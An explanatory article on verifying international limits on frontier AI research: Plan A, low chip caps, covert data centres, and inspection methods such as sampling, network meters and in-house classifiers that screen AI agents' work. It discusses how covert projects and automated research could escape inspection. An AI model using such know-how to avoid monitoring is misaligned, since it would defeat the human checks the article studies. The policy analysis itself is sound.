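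Cotra also thinks transparency would make rules much easier to write and enforce. When METR prepared a report on risks at AI companies, it had to show how each question related to a specific danger before asking it. It couldn't make open-ended requests, such as for a detailed description of a company's training process. If the research were public, outside scientists and rival companies could see whether a developer was breaking a rule, and the drafters wouldn't have to foresee every special case.

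The leading country would lose the most. Cotra notes that the US government would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable secrets, and would give up much of the country's lead over China. Alexander thinks China might agree because it is losing the race and would gain from an enforced tie.

A government running a secret project on undeclared chips could also use every discovery that others published and keep its own to itself. The AI Futures Project answers that methods would spread to such a project but chips wouldn't. Plan A therefore holds back new algorithms and gets most of its progress from additional computing power, which a secret project can't copy. Alexander reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that a state hiding 1.5% of its own computing power would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

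One participant in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement suggested limiting access to cleared researchers, with Chinese researchers always present in American laboratories and American researchers in Chinese ones. Another pointed out that both governments would then know about any breakthrough, and that they are probably best able to run a secret project.

It is also doubtful whether the two countries could slow algorithmic progress. Publication should reduce the incentive to look for new methods, because rivals get them immediately, but a company could still profit from using a discovery first. According to one commenter, a member of the project accepted that slowing algorithms would depend mostly on regulators. Another commenter doubted that regulators could slow progress more than twofold. A new training dataset might make a model more capable while seeming only to make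 it more pleasant to use, and other companies would copy it before regulators in several countries could agree that it had done both.

### Low chip caps and the "dry tinder" objection

Tom Davidson objects in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* (2026) that the extra computing power would itself be dangerous. In Plan A, the world's AI compute grows about 100-fold from 2030 to 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, while the treaty keeps countries from using it for an intelligence explosion. If the treaty collapsed, they could use all of it for research. Davidson compares this to halting a fire outside a city while filling the city with dry tinder. To work out what a collapse would mean, he uses an estimate that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion five times as fast.

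| Year of collapse | Growth in compute since 2030 | Speed of the explosion | Time for what would have taken a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100-fold | 25 times as fast | About two weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000-fold | About 600 times as fast | Less than a day |

If the AI Futures Project's range of 3.5 to 8 for each tenfold change is right, a collapse in 2033 would compress a year into between six and 30 days. Defectors could also start using published algorithms that the treaty had banned. Under Gan's formula, deterring a breakout would take about 26 times as much monitoring with a two-week response window as with a one-year window.

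To deter cheating, the project proposes that the United States put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia and China put its own in Canada, so that each could destroy the other's if it detected a violation. Davidson doubts that either government would carry out the threat. If the United States cheated, China could either join the race or attack, and after an attack both countries would lose their data centres. This would be extremely expensive and would also worsen China's position, because each country would still have some chips in storage, in proportion to what it owned before the deal. The American advantage in chips would therefore grow from about two to one to ten to one.

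Davidson would therefore begin by stopping hardware growth and letting AI improve slowly through better software. A commenter on the project's announcement proposed a similar variant, Plan A*, which would slow progress mainly by tightly restricting the supply of chips instead of through rules about algorithms. The commenter thought this alone could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. The AI Futures Project agrees that such a plan could address Davidson's objection and would be easier to enforce than its own.

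The commenter's estimate is plausible if research depends on compute as heavily as the project believes. Suppose methods would normally improve three- to tenfold a year, so that a 100-fold improvement takes two to four years. If a tenfold cut in compute makes progress six times slower, the same improvement takes about 12 to 25 years. But the delay could be much shorter if Barnett (2025) is right that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

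Davidson and Barnett also worry about different irreversible steps. Davidson prefers to start with low caps because governments can build more data centres later but will be very reluctant to destroy the ones they have. Barnett worries that nobody can withdraw an algorithm once it is widely known. Plan A* would let governments add hardware later, but inspectors would slowly lose the ability to control AI by controlling chips as algorithms improved.

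A low cap does little to reduce a leader's software advantage. If both states have equal chips and keep their research secret, the follower moves along the same path as it would under a higher cap, only more slowly. Human talent also matters more, because each state can run fewer automated researchers.

A lower cap also makes hidden chips more valuable. A secret stock of 100,000 chips adds 1% to a state's allowance if the cap is ten million, but 10% if it is one million. A participant in the discussion of Plan A made a similar point about dismantling the chip industry, saying that 100,000 secret chips might bring little advantage under Plan A but a serious one if nobody else had many.

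Davidson also worries that Plan A would leave China much better placed to win a race if the deal failed, because China would nearly catch up in computing power and fully catch up in algorithms. This counts against parity as a goal. He would like versions that do more to preserve the current balance between the two countries.

### What automation does to inspection

Each of the four terms would give inspectors a different job.

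| Term | What inspectors would have to establish |
|---|---|
| Ban on research | Neither people nor AI systems are doing forbidden research |
| Limit on research's share | How much of the computing power goes to research |
| Shared research | Developers are publishing everything they discover |
| Low chip cap | The state has no undeclared chips |

A secret data centre would undermine all of these treaty terms. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) considers this the most difficult problem and lists 28 mechanisms that could help governments check compliance with a restriction on research. Eight are for detecting or deterring covert projects, 12 for monitoring organisations that have declared themselves, five for checking declared chips, and three for stopping dangerous models, methods and data from spreading.

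As long as people do the research, inspectors can interview them. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of these researchers matter. Governments could also reward those who report a secret project. An American programme that rewards people for reporting financial crime has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher guesses that if states banned the research, the effort going into it would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level.

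These methods work less well against automated research. A secret project today needs both experts and chips, but once AI can do the experts' work, it needs only the chips. Fewer people would then know about the project and could report it, and the threat of prison would not deter the AI systems doing the work. AI systems, particularly small models that can run on consumer hardware, are also easy to copy and much harder to detect than human researchers.

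In a declared data centre, however, automation could make inspection easier. Recording everything human researchers write and say would raise serious legal and moral objections, but Scher expects fewer to intensive monitoring of AI systems. Inspectors could in principle have a complete record of an automated researcher's code, tool use and written reasoning, which they could never get by interviewing people. Whether automation helps or hurts verification overall therefore depends largely on how many of the relevant chips inspectors can find.

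### Telling research from ordinary use

Inspectors could distinguish training from inference without reading anyone's data. With 2025 methods, chips had to exchange far more data in training than in inference, so meters on a data centre's network and power supply could indicate which was happening. Operators could also connect chips through slow links that allow inference but make large-scale training impractical.

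Recognising automated research is harder, because it is mostly inference too. An agent that writes accounting software for a customer and an agent that improves a developer's training code may look the same from outside. Telling them apart requires examining the content of their work. An automated classifier could do this inside the data centre and report only whether it had found forbidden research. Many AI companies already screen the use of their models this way for other purposes. Scher thinks they could screen for AI research without much trouble, but would find it very difficult to prove to foreign inspectors that the screening covered everything.

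Inspectors could instead allow chips to run only approved models that can't do the forbidden research, but current tests can't establish that a model lacks an ability.

Scher sees particular value in checking the code of training runs for unfamiliar methods. A state that secretly discovered a better method would want to use it on its largest clusters, which inspectors would be watching. This check could be quite powerful if Gundlach and colleagues are right that the largest gains appear only in large training runs. But it only works if a treaty bans research or requires states to share it, because an unfamiliar method is not a sign of cheating where secret research is legal.

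Inspectors could check compliance without examining all of a data centre's work. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes devices that record evidence from the data centre's network. The operator would commit to the record in advance, and inspectors would examine random samples of it on isolated machines. If 1% of the recorded work broke the rules, 300 samples would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of including at least one violation. If only 0.1% broke the rules, inspectors would need about 3,000 samples for the same chance.

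Sampling suits a limit on research's share especially well because inspectors only need to estimate a proportion. With 1,000 samples, they could normally estimate a share of 20% to within about 2.5 percentage points. These figures assume that the record is complete and that inspectors can recognise research when they see it.

### What is ready now

According to Scher, governments could begin interviews, whistleblower schemes and intelligence gathering almost immediately, but checks on how chips are used still need much more development. IFP says that no technology for verifying AI is mature and that, by an optimistic count, barely 50 people worldwide are working on it.

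*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the University of Oxford, concludes that states could verify rules for data centres within a few years with serious effort. They would need to install special-purpose hardware and build a data centre that both sides had verified. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the technology Plan A requires would take one to two years. Rodriguez and Cox report that the first hardware would cost billions of dollars but add only about 0.1% to 1% to the price of a new data centre.

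None of these estimates is based on experience with a state determined to cheat. IFP suggests gaining some experience through a contest in which teams run real AI work on small clusters, make mock agreements with each other, and try to catch violations.

If two states signed an agreement before verification tools were ready, IFP expects they would probably have to rely on large-scale inspections or on shutting data centres down. Barnett describes a similar last resort, in which states disconnect their chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm this. That is simple to check, but disconnected chips can't earn money by serving customers. In December 2026, inspectors could have counted the chips in a declared data centre, but they would have had no proven way to tell whether 20% or 40% of the work on them was AI research.
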